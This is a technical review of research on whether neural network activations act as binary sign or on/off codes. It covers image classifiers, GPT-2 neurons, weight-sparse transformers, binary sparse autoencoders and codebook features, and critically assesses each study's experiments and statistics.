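In experiments on image classifiers, Göring and colleagues tested what information the signs of activations contain and what information the network uses. They concluded that classification depends overwhelmingly on the signs. Their results are good evidence that, in wide and deep networks, the signs in the last hidden layer are enough to choose the class. The evidence about earlier layers is much weaker, and magnitudes may still matter there.

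The experiments covered three network designs. In plain networks, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. ResNets slide small filters across the image and add each block's input to its output. Vision transformers treat patches of the image as tokens. The activation functions were ReLU, GELU, tanh and SiLU, which multiplies z by the logistic function σ(z) and behaves much like GELU.

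### Predicting the class from signs alone

The on/off patterns of activations in an image classifier contain most of the information needed to identify an object. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) set each response in a trained network to 1 if it was positive and 0 otherwise, then trained a linear classifier on the result. Accuracy fell only slightly, and hardly at all for the fully connected layers near the output.

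He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, treated the on/off pattern of a whole network as a hash of the image. In most networks, nearly every training image had its own pattern, so the strict definition of a binary code holds trivially. Images of the same class also had similar patterns, which is more informative. To classify a new image of a handwritten digit, the researchers found the known images with the most similar patterns and took a vote among their labels. With patterns from five kinds of convolutional network, this method was right 98.6% to 99.5% of the time.

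Even in an untrained network, nearly every digit image had its own pattern, but the patterns were of little use for classification. In trained networks with five hidden layers of 40 neurons, patterns in the first layer were almost all unique and predicted the class poorly. In later layers, more images shared a pattern and predictions improved, until the last layer alone did about as well as the whole network.

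Göring and colleagues used only that last layer. They recorded its signs for every training image, then classified each test image by a vote among the 15 training images whose signs differed from its own in the fewest places. They did this for 540 networks, covering the three designs, four activation functions, three datasets, five training-set sizes and three random starting points. Accuracy was generally close to the network's own. They also varied the number of neighbours for three plain SiLU networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, which gives a sense of the differences:

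| Network | Own accuracy | Vote among 10 nearest by sign |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers of 256 neurons | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| 8 layers of 1,024 neurons | 82.6% | 78.0% |
| 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 83.0% | 82.6% |

Signs are sufficient only in networks that are both wide and deep, and Göring and colleagues place the middle network near the edge of that range. Oddly, though, the wider of the two eight-layer networks has the larger gap.

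Göring and colleagues found that their plain networks were far from neural collapse, in which long training draws all activations for a class towards a single point. Collapse would be one possible explanation for the agreement, because almost any description of collapsed activations, including their signs, would identify the class. In the plain networks, activations varied more within classes than between them across most widths and depths. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest average activation gave at most about 70% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the networks themselves.

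The results for vision transformers suggest caution in interpreting the nearest-neighbour test. In these models, the signs come from coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary, yet the nearest-neighbour vote tracked the network's accuracy. A sign hash would be expected to produce this result without any single coordinate acting as a switch.

Signs can preserve much more about an image than its class. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) trained networks to reconstruct images from the activations of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Keeping the signs but giving every activation the same magnitude hardly changed the reconstructions. This robustness appeared only in networks trained to classify with dropout, while autoencoders were very sensitive to such changes. Magnitudes still mattered in AlexNet's fully connected layers, where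 removing a random half of the activations did substantial damage but removing the smallest half did little. The paper suggests that the exact values may indicate how important each feature is, which would fit a mixed code.

A nearest-neighbour vote and a newly trained classifier both replace the network's own output layer. *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015) shows that this can greatly affect accuracy. Binarising the last layer's features made an ordinary network much less accurate when its output layer was left unchanged, but retraining that layer on the binary features raised accuracy to 98.37%. The binary features still held the information needed for classification, but the original output layer had relied on something that binarisation removed. In a network trained with an activation function that pushes units towards two values, binarising did not reduce accuracy, even without retraining.

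### Splitting the score into signs and a remainder

To find out how far a network's own output layer depends on signs, Göring and colleagues split its score for each class into two parts. The score for class c is

f_c = Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ Mⱼ + b_c,

where the sum runs over the d neurons in the last hidden layer, Sⱼ and Mⱼ are the sign and magnitude of neuron j, and w_cj is its weight for class c. Let μⱼ(s) be the average magnitude of neuron j when its sign is s. Then

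f_c = [Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ μⱼ(Sⱼ) + b_c] + [Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ (Mⱼ − μⱼ(Sⱼ))].

The first bracket depends only on the signs, and the second is the remainder. Suppose a ReLU neuron averages 3 when it is on and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat". If it outputs 3.4 for a photograph, it adds 1.7 to the cat score, of which 1.5 belongs to the sign-only part and 0.2 to the remainder.

Dropping the remainder is the same as binarising the last layer. The prediction changes only if the remainder outweighs the sign-only margin, which is the winning class's lead over a rival when only signs count. Width helps because the margin grows faster than the remainder. If each of d neurons has a sign that favours the winning class by 0.1 on average, the margin is 0.1d. If the neurons' remainders are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, they partly cancel and their sum is typically about √d. With 100 neurons, the margin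 and the remainder are both about 10, so the remainder often changes the prediction. With 10,000 neurons, the margin is 1,000 and the remainder is about 100.

Göring and colleagues call the ratio of margin to typical remainder, for the closest rival, Z. They prove that the share of images on which the sign-only classifier disagrees with the full network is at most

(C − 1) × the average of 1/Z²,

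where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, the bound says nothing if Z is 3 and allows up to 9% disagreement if Z is 10. Plain SiLU networks with 6 or 12 layers and at least 64 neurons per layer had median values of about 4 to 10 on CIFAR-10. If the remainder has no heavier tails than a Gaussian, a stricter bound applies, which already falls below 1% at Z = 4.

The calculation assumes the remainders are nearly independent. In moderately wide networks, the squared remainder averaged 1.5 to 3 times what independence would give, so the remainder itself was at most about 1.7 times as large. At widths of 512 and above, correlations between neurons sometimes reached about 0.6, because most neurons were always on or always off. Göring and colleagues note that Z is already large at those widths. Still, a neuron that never changes sign contributes nothing to the sign code, so a minority of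 neurons must supply most of the information.

Width helps only if the signs already favour the right class. With one hidden layer they hardly did, and Z stayed below 0.23 even with 4,096 neurons. On SVHN, the sign-only classifier at that depth agreed with the full network on fewer than 35% of images. At a width of 128, agreement rose from about 50% with two layers to 85% with four. The theorem assumes the size of the signs' advantage, so it explains why width helps but not why depth does.

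By definition, the sign-only classifier agrees with the network on exactly those images where every sign-only margin is positive. Göring and colleagues also report this equivalence and take it as confirmation of the mechanism, but it would hold in any network.

The theorem gives no guarantee for tanh networks. Their positive and negative outputs have nearly equal average magnitudes, which leaves a small sign-only margin, and Z is only about 0.5 at every width and depth listed. Z can also be low for ResNets, because each block adds to what earlier blocks computed, which makes the remainder larger. For both kinds of network, Göring and colleagues regard changing the activations directly as the stronger evidence.

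### Flipping signs and randomising magnitudes

In the flipping test, they multiplied a random share of the activations in every hidden layer by −1 and let the errors spread to later layers. Flipping 20% reduced accuracy to chance, and 10% was enough for ResNet-18 and for plain tanh networks on SVHN. In the magnitude test, they gave every hidden activation a random magnitude and the sign it had in an unmodified run. ResNet-18 networks kept 93% to 95% accuracy with all four activation functions. Most plain networks lost more than 30 percentage points, although tanh networks on SVHN fell only from 80% to 78%.

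The theory and the interventions therefore support the sign code most strongly in different networks. Z is high in plain SiLU networks and low in tanh networks and ResNets, but the magnitude test favours tanh networks and ResNets. (The study's summary also credits vision transformers with causal evidence, though the interventions covered only plain networks and ResNets.)

Imposing the original signs makes the magnitude test easier to pass, because the unmodified network may have needed magnitudes to compute those signs. For example, suppose two neurons are both on, and a neuron in the next layer computes the first minus the second. Whether that neuron switches on depends entirely on the two magnitudes, but in the test it keeps the sign it had in the unmodified network.

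When every magnitude is random, the output depends only on the signs imposed on the last hidden layer and that layer's random magnitudes. Randomising the earlier layers has no further effect, because the experimenters overwrite any changes it causes in the last hidden layer. A network could therefore pass the test even if every hidden layer except the last used a graded code.

Göring and colleagues defend the design as a mediation test, which holds one route from input to output at its normal values, disrupts the other and measures how much of the effect remains. By that standard, the ResNet result is strong, because the output layer can classify the image from the right signs and almost nothing else. But the test can't show that the network would compute the right signs without magnitudes.

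The flipping test has no such protection, and its errors accumulate. If each of eight layers copies a bit and flips it 20% of the time, the final bit is right only 51% of the time, compared with 80% after a single layer. Redundancy in a real network could correct some errors, but new flips also occur at every layer.

Flipping signs only in the last hidden layer would be a fairer comparison. Multiplying a random 20% of its activations by −1 reduces each neuron's average contribution to 80% − 20% = 60% of its original size. Apart from their biases, all the class scores shrink by the same factor, and the random errors partly cancel in a wide layer. The reasoning behind the theorem therefore suggests that a wide network would often still choose the right class. If so, the collapse to chance comes largely from errors spreading through the layers and doesn't measure how much the output layer depends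 on each sign.

Flipping signs doesn't always change the activations more than randomising magnitudes does. If the activations follow a Gaussian centred on zero and the new magnitudes come from the same distribution, randomising every magnitude causes an average squared change equal to 73% of the mean squared activation. Flipping 20% of the signs causes 80%, but flipping 10% causes only 40%. The comparison with the 10% flip favours the sign code, but the errors are still spread differently, because flipping changes only some of the activations and randomising changes nearly all of them.

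Both tests can also create values that the network never produces. This is clearest for ReLU, whose zeros have to be assigned a sign. The study's appendix counts zero as negative but doesn't say how the interventions treat zeros. Multiplying a zero by −1 changes nothing, so if half the neurons in a ReLU layer output zero, flipping the signs of 20% of the layer alters only about 10% of its values. Randomising magnitudes, taken literally, would turn every zero into a negative value, which a ReLU can't produce.

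Those negative outputs could make the magnitude test harder to pass. Suppose every neuron outputs 3 when on and 0 when off, and the test changes these to 3 and −3. The new value is always twice the old value minus 3, so no information is lost. But each class's score now includes an extra −3 times the sum of its weights. This extra term differs between classes, so it may change which class scores highest. A similar shift would occur in SiLU and GELU networks if the random magnitudes were as large for negative activations as for positive ones. It would not occur in tanh networks, because their positive and negative magnitudes already match. Part of the 30-point loss may therefore come from this shift, and refitting one constant per class would show how much.

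ResNets also have the advantage of averaging each filter's output over all positions in the image before classifying, which lets many of the random magnitudes cancel. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention create unnatural activations. Some are harmless, but others switch on hidden circuits and give misleading support for a hypothesis.

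### Replacing one layer and letting the rest run

An older experiment comes closer to testing whether earlier layers need magnitudes. Jung and colleagues, who did the work in 2020 and published it in 2024, binarised a single layer of a trained ReLU network. They left inactive neurons at 0 and gave all active neurons the same value, scaled to match the layer's real activations. The remaining layers then ran normally, with no signs imposed and no retraining.

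The effect on accuracy depended on which layer was binarised. In a small network with five convolutional layers, trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10, binarising the last convolutional layer left accuracy close to normal, but binarising a middle layer reduced it considerably. A similar network for handwritten digits kept more than 90% accuracy with its first or last layer binarised, but did worse with a middle layer binarised. VGG16, a much larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs, showed the same tendency, with more fluctuation from layer to layer. In the CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was highest after binarising the layer with the fewest neurons on.

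These results suggest that image classifiers use something close to a binary code near the output and depend more on magnitudes in the middle layers. Göring and colleagues' magnitude test would not detect this pattern. However, Jung and colleagues gave all the active neurons in a layer one common value. If some neurons normally output 1 when on and others 10, this distorts the layer far more than giving each neuron its own average would, so Jung and colleagues treat the accuracies as a lower bound on the information in the on/off patterns.

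They also asked whether magnitudes might follow from the on/off patterns of earlier layers. To test this, they used the path count, which is the number of routes from the input to a neuron that pass only through active neurons and nonzero weights. Setting every nonzero weight to 1, keeping inactive neurons at 0 and feeding in an input of all ones gives this count. For example, a neuron that receives input from three active neurons with path counts of 4, 2 and 5 has a path count of 11. If neurons with more active paths had larger activations, magnitudes would add little to what the patterns already contain.

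In the digit network, replacing activations with path counts preserved accuracy better than replacing them with on/off values. In the CIFAR-10 network and VGG16, path counts did no better, and in some layers of VGG16 they did worse. Jung and colleagues also compared path counts with the absolute value of z, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. In the digit network, the correlation was 0.40 in the second layer and below 0.07 in the next three, although they describe the two as highly correlated. In the CIFAR-10 network, it was close to zero throughout. The correlations after the ReLU were much higher, but mainly because both measures are zero for inactive neurons. Magnitudes therefore depend on the sizes and signs of the weights, which path counts ignore.

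Göring and colleagues limit their conclusions to small image benchmarks, to classification, and to activation functions that preserve the sign of z. Their theory mainly covers plain networks. They leave larger networks, language models and tasks with numerical outputs to future work, although *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) had reported a similar test on transformers' residual streams a few months earlier. Classification accuracy also depends only on which class has the highest score, so a network that used a mixed code, with magnitudes determining its confidence, would keep its accuracy in these tests.

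### Training networks not to share patterns

Göring and colleagues also changed the patterns during training. If networks generalise because images of the same class have similar signs, preventing that similarity should harm performance on new images. They added a penalty to the training loss:

L_rep = the average of (gᵢ · gⱼ)² over all pairs of images i and j from the same class.

Here g is a vector with one entry per hidden neuron. Each entry is close to 1 if the neuron is on and close to 0 if it is off, and the vector is then rescaled to length 1. The penalty is zero only if no two images of the same class activate any of the same neurons.

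They trained a plain SiLU network with eight layers of 1,024 neurons on SVHN. With the penalty, training accuracy still reached 97%, but test accuracy was about 40%, compared with about 83% for an ordinary network of the same size. A measure of how often an image's five nearest neighbours by sign belong to its class fell to 0.34. Across normally trained networks of different sizes, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with test accuracy. ReLU and GELU networks also did much worse with the penalty, while tanh networks were partly robust.

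The experiment shows that the penalty makes a network memorise its training images without generalising. It doesn't separate the effect of the signs from that of the magnitudes, because two ReLU activation vectors with no active neurons in common are perpendicular whatever their magnitudes. Pushing the on/off patterns apart therefore pushes the full activations apart, so a network with a graded code should also generalise badly under the penalty. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may affect other, correlated properties.

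A version of the penalty that acted directly on signs, counting shared inactive neurons as well as shared active ones, had less consistent effects in ReLU, SiLU and GELU networks, either destabilising training or allowing the network to generalise to some extent. Göring and colleagues explain that two images can have perpendicular sign codes, agreeing on exactly half the neurons, while a quarter of all neurons are still active for both. In these networks, same-class images seem to need a shared set of active neurons, which can transmit graded values as well as binary ones.

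### Explaining predictions with bit vectors

On/off patterns can help explain a classifier even if it also uses magnitudes. *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (2020) turns each image's activations into a string of bits, then explains a prediction by showing the training images of the predicted class with the most similar strings. To get the bits, it fits a mixture of Gaussians to the histogram of each neuron's activations and records which components a value lies close to, rather than using a threshold at zero. *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) does threshold at zero, and compares bit vectors from the 17 ReLU layers of ResNet-50 for normal images and for images altered to fool the network.

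Other methods draw a heat map of the regions that led to a prediction. A class activation map is a weighted sum of the outputs of a late convolutional layer, with each filter weighted by its importance for the chosen class. Jamil (2025), in *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks*, argues that using magnitudes conflates whether a unit takes part with how strongly it responds. Jamil's method, Quant-CAM, uses bit vectors that take up about a sixtieth of the space. On ResNet-50, it beat Score-CAM, which perturbs the image, by 8% on a test that deletes the most important pixels first and by 2% on one that adds them back. It also took minutes instead of the hours Score-CAM needed, and performed about as well as gradient-based methods.

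Jung and colleagues compared on/off maps with maps that used full activations. They tiled four photographs into one image and checked whether each map pointed to the tile containing a chosen class. Over 20,000 trials per network, the on/off maps were slightly more accurate:

| Network | Full activations | On/off values |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| ResNet18 | 96.3% | 97.2% |

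Full activations did better on another test, which ranks individual pixels by importance and measures how accuracy changes as they are removed in that order. The on/off pattern was thus enough to locate the object, but magnitudes helped show how much each part contributed.

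## Language models: neurons and learned features reduced to on or off

An image classifier only has to give the right class the highest score, while a language model has to assign a probability to every possible next token. Small differences in activations can change those probabilities, so magnitudes are more useful in a language model than in a classifier. Researchers have looked for binary codes both in the language model's own neurons and in features that a second network extracts from its activations.

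### Eight neurons in the last layer of GPT-2

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, argues that neurons in GPT-2 Small act as switches for continuous signals. The model has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each, and Balogh ran it on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. For each layer, Balogh fitted the linear map that best predicts the layer's output from its input, then measured how far the real output was from the prediction for each token. A token needs nonlinear processing if this distance is large; otherwise, the linear map could have replaced the layer for that token with little loss.

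Balogh counted a neuron as on when its output exceeded 0.1. In the last layer, seven neurons were on for 75% to 99% of the tokens in the most linear quarter, but for only 16% to 26% of the most nonlinear 5%. Neuron 2123 did the opposite, with 0.4% and 81%. The more of the seven neurons are on, the less often neuron 2123 is on and the smaller the layer's output:

| How many of the seven are on | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 on | Average length of the layer's output | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
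|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 32% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10% |

In Balogh's interpretation, the seven neurons signal that a token needs no special treatment, and neuron 2123 switches on when they disagree. The code would then be mixed, with the on/off pattern determining whether a token gets nonlinear processing and the magnitudes determining what that processing adds.

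Balogh describes neuron 2123 as 93% to 98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven. This figure is the share of tokens with exactly one of the two neurons on, among tokens with at least one on, and most of it comes from how often the neurons fire. Neuron 2123 is on for 11.3% of tokens and neuron 2, one of the seven, for 78.3%. If they fired independently, they would be 89% exclusive, compared with 95.7% in the data. Neuron 2 is on for about a third of the tokens that activate neuron 2123, so the two are clearly related but not strictly exclusive.

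The pattern does not depend on the threshold of 0.1, because neuron 2123 fired less often as more of the seven neurons were on at all five thresholds Balogh tried, from 0.01 to 1. But the same test is evidence against a gap between on and off outputs. The seven neurons were on for an average of 79% of tokens at a threshold of 0.01, 75% at 0.1, 51% at 0.5 and 23% at 1, so their outputs lie between 0.1 and 1 on about half of all tokens. If there were a gap in that range, moving the threshold across it would have barely changed these percentages.

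Balogh also ran two controls. The first compared the real group with 1,000 random groups, each containing seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active neuron, and none matched the real pattern. In the real group, the firing rate of neuron 2123 fell by 94 percentage points as the number of active neurons among the other seven rose from none to all. The largest drop in any random group was 54 points. However, Balogh had picked the real neurons because their firing rates differed most between linear and nonlinear tokens, which gave them an advantage over the random groups.

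The second control was an untrained GPT-2 Small, which didn't show the pattern. Neuron 2123 fired on about 78% of tokens regardless of how many of the other seven neurons were on, and the length of the layer's output didn't vary. The pattern therefore isn't a by-product of GELU or the architecture. However, because the two networks have different weights, neurons with the same number don't correspond to each other. Searching the untrained network for its own most switch-like neurons would have been a stronger control.

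### How much the on/off values predict

Balogh trained classifiers to identify the most nonlinear quarter of tokens from the activations of eight neurons, using either on/off or exact values. Only one of the eight neurons was among the original seven. Accuracy was 79.2% with on/off values and 78.8% with exact values. Balogh concludes that binarising loses essentially no information about which tokens need nonlinear processing.

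However, even the exact values improved little on guessing. Three quarters of the tokens belong to the other group, so always guessing that group would be right 75% of the time. The on/off values add 4.2 percentage points to this and the exact values 3.8, out of a possible 25. The exact values did worse even though the on/off values can be calculated from them, probably because the classifier, a logistic regression, can only use a weighted sum of its inputs. Thresholding adds a step that the classifier can't compute from the exact values. A more flexible classifier might predict better from the exact values.

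Magnitudes mattered more when Balogh predicted the length of the layer's output. On/off values explained 22% of the variance, while exact values explained 36%. This fits a mixed code, but a graded code would give a similar result. Both comparisons also measure what the activations predict, not what later layers use.

Balogh's other argument for switches is that polynomials fail to predict the nonlinear part of a layer's output. On the most nonlinear tokens, they explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in the last layer. But these fits could fail as easily on a smooth function of many variables as on a set of switches. Balogh first reduced each input to 50 numbers, and a full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 terms, while only about 7,000 tokens were available for fitting. Leaving out the terms that combine variables would avoid this problem, but then the polynomial couldn't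 represent interactions between variables.

### Removing the layer, and removing the neuron

The last column of the table comes from an intervention in which Balogh set the whole output of the last MLP to zero for tokens at each level of agreement. Perplexity rose by 43% when none of the seven neurons were on and by 10% when all of them were, so the pattern predicts how much the layer matters. But zeroing the output removes the on/off pattern and the magnitudes together, so it can't distinguish between kinds of code. The layer's output is also 2.8 times as long when none of the seven are on, and removing a longer vector would probably raise perplexity more under any code.

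Changing neuron 2123 alone is closer to a test of the switch. Setting it to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every level of agreement, and forcing it on when the seven agreed had no measurable effect. Balogh therefore calls the neuron diagnostic rather than causal, meaning that it reflects the agreement without affecting the prediction. The other neurons may still form a binary code together. Testing this would require binarising all 3,072 neurons and measuring the next-token loss.

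Balogh found similar patterns in the first layer and the last five layers of GPT-2 Small, but not in the other six. The patterns did not replicate in GPT-2 Medium or Large. In one layer of Medium, neuron 2123 fired on about 2% of tokens regardless of the other neurons' activity. However, Balogh tested neurons with the same numbers as in the small model. There is no reason to expect these to play the same roles, so the larger models could have switches elsewhere. Balogh also suggests that small networks may develop sharp switching because they lack the width for smoother solutions.

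### Models trained to have simpler circuits

Neurons in ordinary language models often respond to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what their on and off states mean. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided this by training small transformers on Python code with nearly all weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, called channels in the paper, so each channel can have its own meaning.

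One circuit predicts whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP writes to two channels. The first is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the second channel's value to the end of the string. The sign of that value therefore gives the type of mark, as in a sign code. One would expect a two-valued channel here, because the task has only two answers.

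Gao and colleagues then trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. They gradually moved the sparse model's quotation-type channel from its value for a double quotation mark towards its value for a single one, and made the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of producing a single mark rose steeply. This could reflect a switch in the model or just the softmax, which turns a steady change in scores into an S-shaped change in probability. The rise was less steep in a similar experiment on a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon.

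Some features in these models cannot be binarised because their magnitude also carries information, and a full explanation of them must account for it. Gao and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method.

### Sparse autoencoders with binary features

For ordinary models, researchers usually study features from sparse autoencoders. These features have a similar problem, since many make sense only when they are strongly active. For example, one feature in the language model SmolLM2-135M responds mostly to documentation inside Python code, but its weakest activations occur in all sorts of other text. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose removed the difference between weak and strong by allowing only the values 0 and 1. Their autoencoder has no adjustable coefficients and simply adds up a fixed vector for each active feature:

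x ≈ x₀ + the sum of dᵢ over all features i that are on.

They also trained binary transcoders. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Most of their experiments used skip-transcoders, which add a linear map directly from the input to the output. That map transmits exact values, so graded information can reach the output even in a binary skip-transcoder.

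Like the binarised networks described earlier, these autoencoders need a substitute for the gradient of the step from 0 to 1. The forward pass uses the step itself: it keeps the k largest pre-activations and turns each positive one into 1. The backward pass uses the slope of the logistic function instead,

σ(z)(1 − σ(z)),

which is 0.25 at z = 0, about 0.02 at z = 4 and 0.00005 at z = 10. Features close to switching therefore learn the most. Suppose z is 0.5 and the loss would fall if the feature contributed slightly less. Training lowers z a little, which has no effect on the output until z passes zero, when the output drops from 1 to 0 all at once. The substitute slope is thus only a rough guide to what a change in z will do. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose found training more stable when they added a temperature of 2, which makes the logistic curve less steep.

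Binary features explained less of the variation in the activations than features with magnitudes did, and the next-token loss rose more when the researchers put the reconstructions back into the language model. However, these comparisons used the same number of active features for both kinds of autoencoder, which puts the binary ones at a disadvantage because each of their features carries less information. In the earlier example of 32,768 features with 64 on, the pattern and the magnitudes together could hold 920 bits. A binary autoencoder could have about 93 features on for the same number of bits. Comparing the autoencoders at equal numbers of bits would be a fairer test of whether magnitudes are worth including.

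### Why the gain in interpretability disappears

To score a feature, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose showed a language model 40 passages that activate it and asked for an explanation. A language model then used the explanation to predict which of 100 new passages activated the feature, as half of them did. A feature scores well if these predictions are accurate. Averaged over features, binary skip-transcoders for SmolLM2-135M scored at least as well as continuous ones in every layer and at every value of k.

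When the researchers weighted each feature by how often it fires, the binary versions often scored lower because a group of their features were on very often and had no clear meaning. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was on for more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was on for more than 10%.

A few such features can dominate the weighted score. Suppose an autoencoder has 1,000 features that are each on for 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and ten that are each on for half of all tokens and score 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, but a typical token activates one of the high-scoring features and five of the low-scoring ones, so the weighted average is 0.57. The weighted score is more relevant for understanding what the model is doing on a particular token.

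Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose suspect that the frequent features carry the information that weak activations carried before. If they are right, binarising moved the hard-to-interpret information into those features instead of removing it. A binary autoencoder would plausibly need such features because it can't make a vector longer or shorter. It has to adjust the total by adding other vectors, and those will be on in many unrelated contexts.

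In a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, however, the binary skip-transcoder still scored higher after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 when the sorting model judged a highlighted token and 0.70 against 0.67 when it judged the whole passage. This result comes from a single training run, whereas the researchers trained three of each kind for the smaller model, so it is unclear whether model size made the difference.

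Binary features also did well on sparse probing, which trains a classifier to recognise a concept from only a few features. In the smaller model, they were less accurate than continuous features in the first layer tested (64.5% against 69.4%) but more accurate in the other three, by 1.7 to 6.6 percentage points. These results and the higher next-token loss are what one would expect if the set of active features identifies concepts and the magnitudes add something else the model needs. Even so, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose do not recommend binary features for most purposes, though they suggest that future autoencoders could mix binary and continuous ones.

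### Penalising frequent features directly

A different training objective can prevent the very frequent features. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also turn each feature into 0 or 1 and use the logistic slope for training, but instead of fixing the number of active features, they penalise the entropy of the features over a batch of 512 activation vectors. A feature that is on for a share p of the batch adds −p log₂ p to the penalty, which is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.07 when p is 1%. The entropies of single features add up to the entropy of the whole pattern only if the features are independent, so a second penalty discourages features from varying together.

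With this objective, most features were rarely on, and the frequent ones that appear in ordinary autoencoders were largely absent. The table compares binary autoencoders with TopK autoencoders of the same size, trained on the language model Llama 3.2-1B:

| Layer | Reconstruction loss, binary / TopK | Interpretable features, binary / TopK | Average score, binary / TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004 / 0.002 | 2,249 / 2,614 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
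| 9 | 0.006 / 0.004 | 3,370 / 2,389 | 0.37 / 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.010 / 0.008 | 3,882 / 2,540 | 0.36 / 0.44 |
| 14 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 3,963 / 1,900 | 0.32 / 0.39 |

Binary autoencoders found more interpretable features in three of the four layers, but the standard was low, since a feature counted as interpretable if its explanation fitted at least one of the new examples. Cho and colleagues attribute the binary autoencoder's lower average scores to complex features that are hard to describe, and report that it scores higher once some low-scoring features are removed.

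Cho and colleagues also say that binarising caused no significant extra loss of information. That is roughly true compared with TopK, but an ordinary ReLU autoencoder had a reconstruction loss of 0.00003 in layer 14, more than 1,000 times lower than the binary one. In a separate experiment, they used the binary code to compress activations to about 1% of their original size. At the standard penalty, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.82 with the originals, which corresponds to an angle of 35° to 47°. They did not measure how much these reconstruction errors would raise the next-token loss.

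Their test of what more bits would add is more informative about the code. They grouped C bits into one number with 2ᶜ levels and multiplied each feature's vector by that number, keeping the number of vectors the same. In layer 11, this gave:

| Bits per feature | Levels | Reconstruction loss | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0110 | 3,882 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0077 | 2,951 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0070 | 2,170 |
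| 4 | 16 | 0.0066 | 2,029 |

The second bit reduces the loss by 30%, and the third and fourth together reduce it by another 10% of the original value. If all the features were binary, levels beyond two should have made little difference. The small gains beyond four levels don't prove that four are enough, because some of the remaining loss comes from having too few vectors or the wrong ones, and adding levels wouldn't fix that.

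The number of interpretable features falls as levels are added. Cho and colleagues suggest that this is because a binary autoencoder has to split a continuous property, such as the amount of red in a colour, into several on/off features, which a feature with more levels can merge. A large number of binary features is therefore not evidence that the model itself has that many on/off features. They also found that the number of active binary features roughly doubled between layers 5 and 14, and take this as a sign that continuous features are more common in later layers. Image classifiers showed the reverse pattern, with binarising doing less damage near the output than in the middle. But the two measurements are very different, and Cho and colleagues say their explanation needs more work.

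One of their experiments tested whether the features affect behaviour. The researchers calculated how the features differed on average between prompts with eight worked examples and prompts with none, then added the corresponding vector to prompts without examples. The vector from the binary autoencoder improved accuracy more than those from other autoencoders. But the intervention was graded, because averaging turned the bits into fractions and the researchers also varied the strength of the added vector.

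### Replacing activations with a few codes

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, retrained the language model itself to work with discrete activations, whereas an autoencoder leaves the model unchanged. They gave a layer a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes. The network replaces the layer's activation vector a with the sum of the k codes closest to it in direction, measured by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so doubling a would change nothing. The codes are also added without coefficients, so the only information passed to later layers is which k codes the network chose.

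They first tried this on an artificial task with 100 states, each of which could be followed by any of ten others. The network saw each state as two digits and had to predict the next digit. With one code active in every attention head and MLP, it predicted the next digit almost as well as an ordinary network (45.3% accuracy against 46.4%). But when it generated sequences, only 64% of its transitions were valid, compared with 97% for the ordinary network. With 128 active codes, 96% were valid.

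In the network with one active code, many codes corresponded to a single state, or to a digit within a state. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the MLP codes for one state with those for another, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. Because the MLPs had no magnitudes to transmit, this shift is clear evidence that the network used a discrete code. But the code was discrete by design, so the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary network would learn one.

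The method was more costly in a real language model. The table gives results for a model with 410 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles:

| Codebooks | Active codes | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 2.41 | 11.1 |
| one per attention head | 8 | 2.74 | 15.5 |
| one per attention head | 64 | 2.55 | 12.8 |
| one per MLP | 100 | 3.03 | 20.7 |
| 16 per MLP | 64 each | 2.57 | 13.1 |

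With eight codes per attention head, the model did about as well as an ordinary one with 160 million parameters, which had a loss of 2.72. Using more codes recovers much of the lost performance but makes the code less restrictive. With hundreds of codes active, the network can represent how much of something is present by choosing more or fewer codes that point in a similar direction. Each language model had codebooks only in its attention layers or only in its MLPs, so the other layers could still transmit exact values.

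In preliminary experiments, Tamkin and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the codebooks to match its activations. Performance was significantly worse than when they retrained the weights too. The original model therefore seems to depend on details the codes leave out, although better codebooks might have captured more of them.

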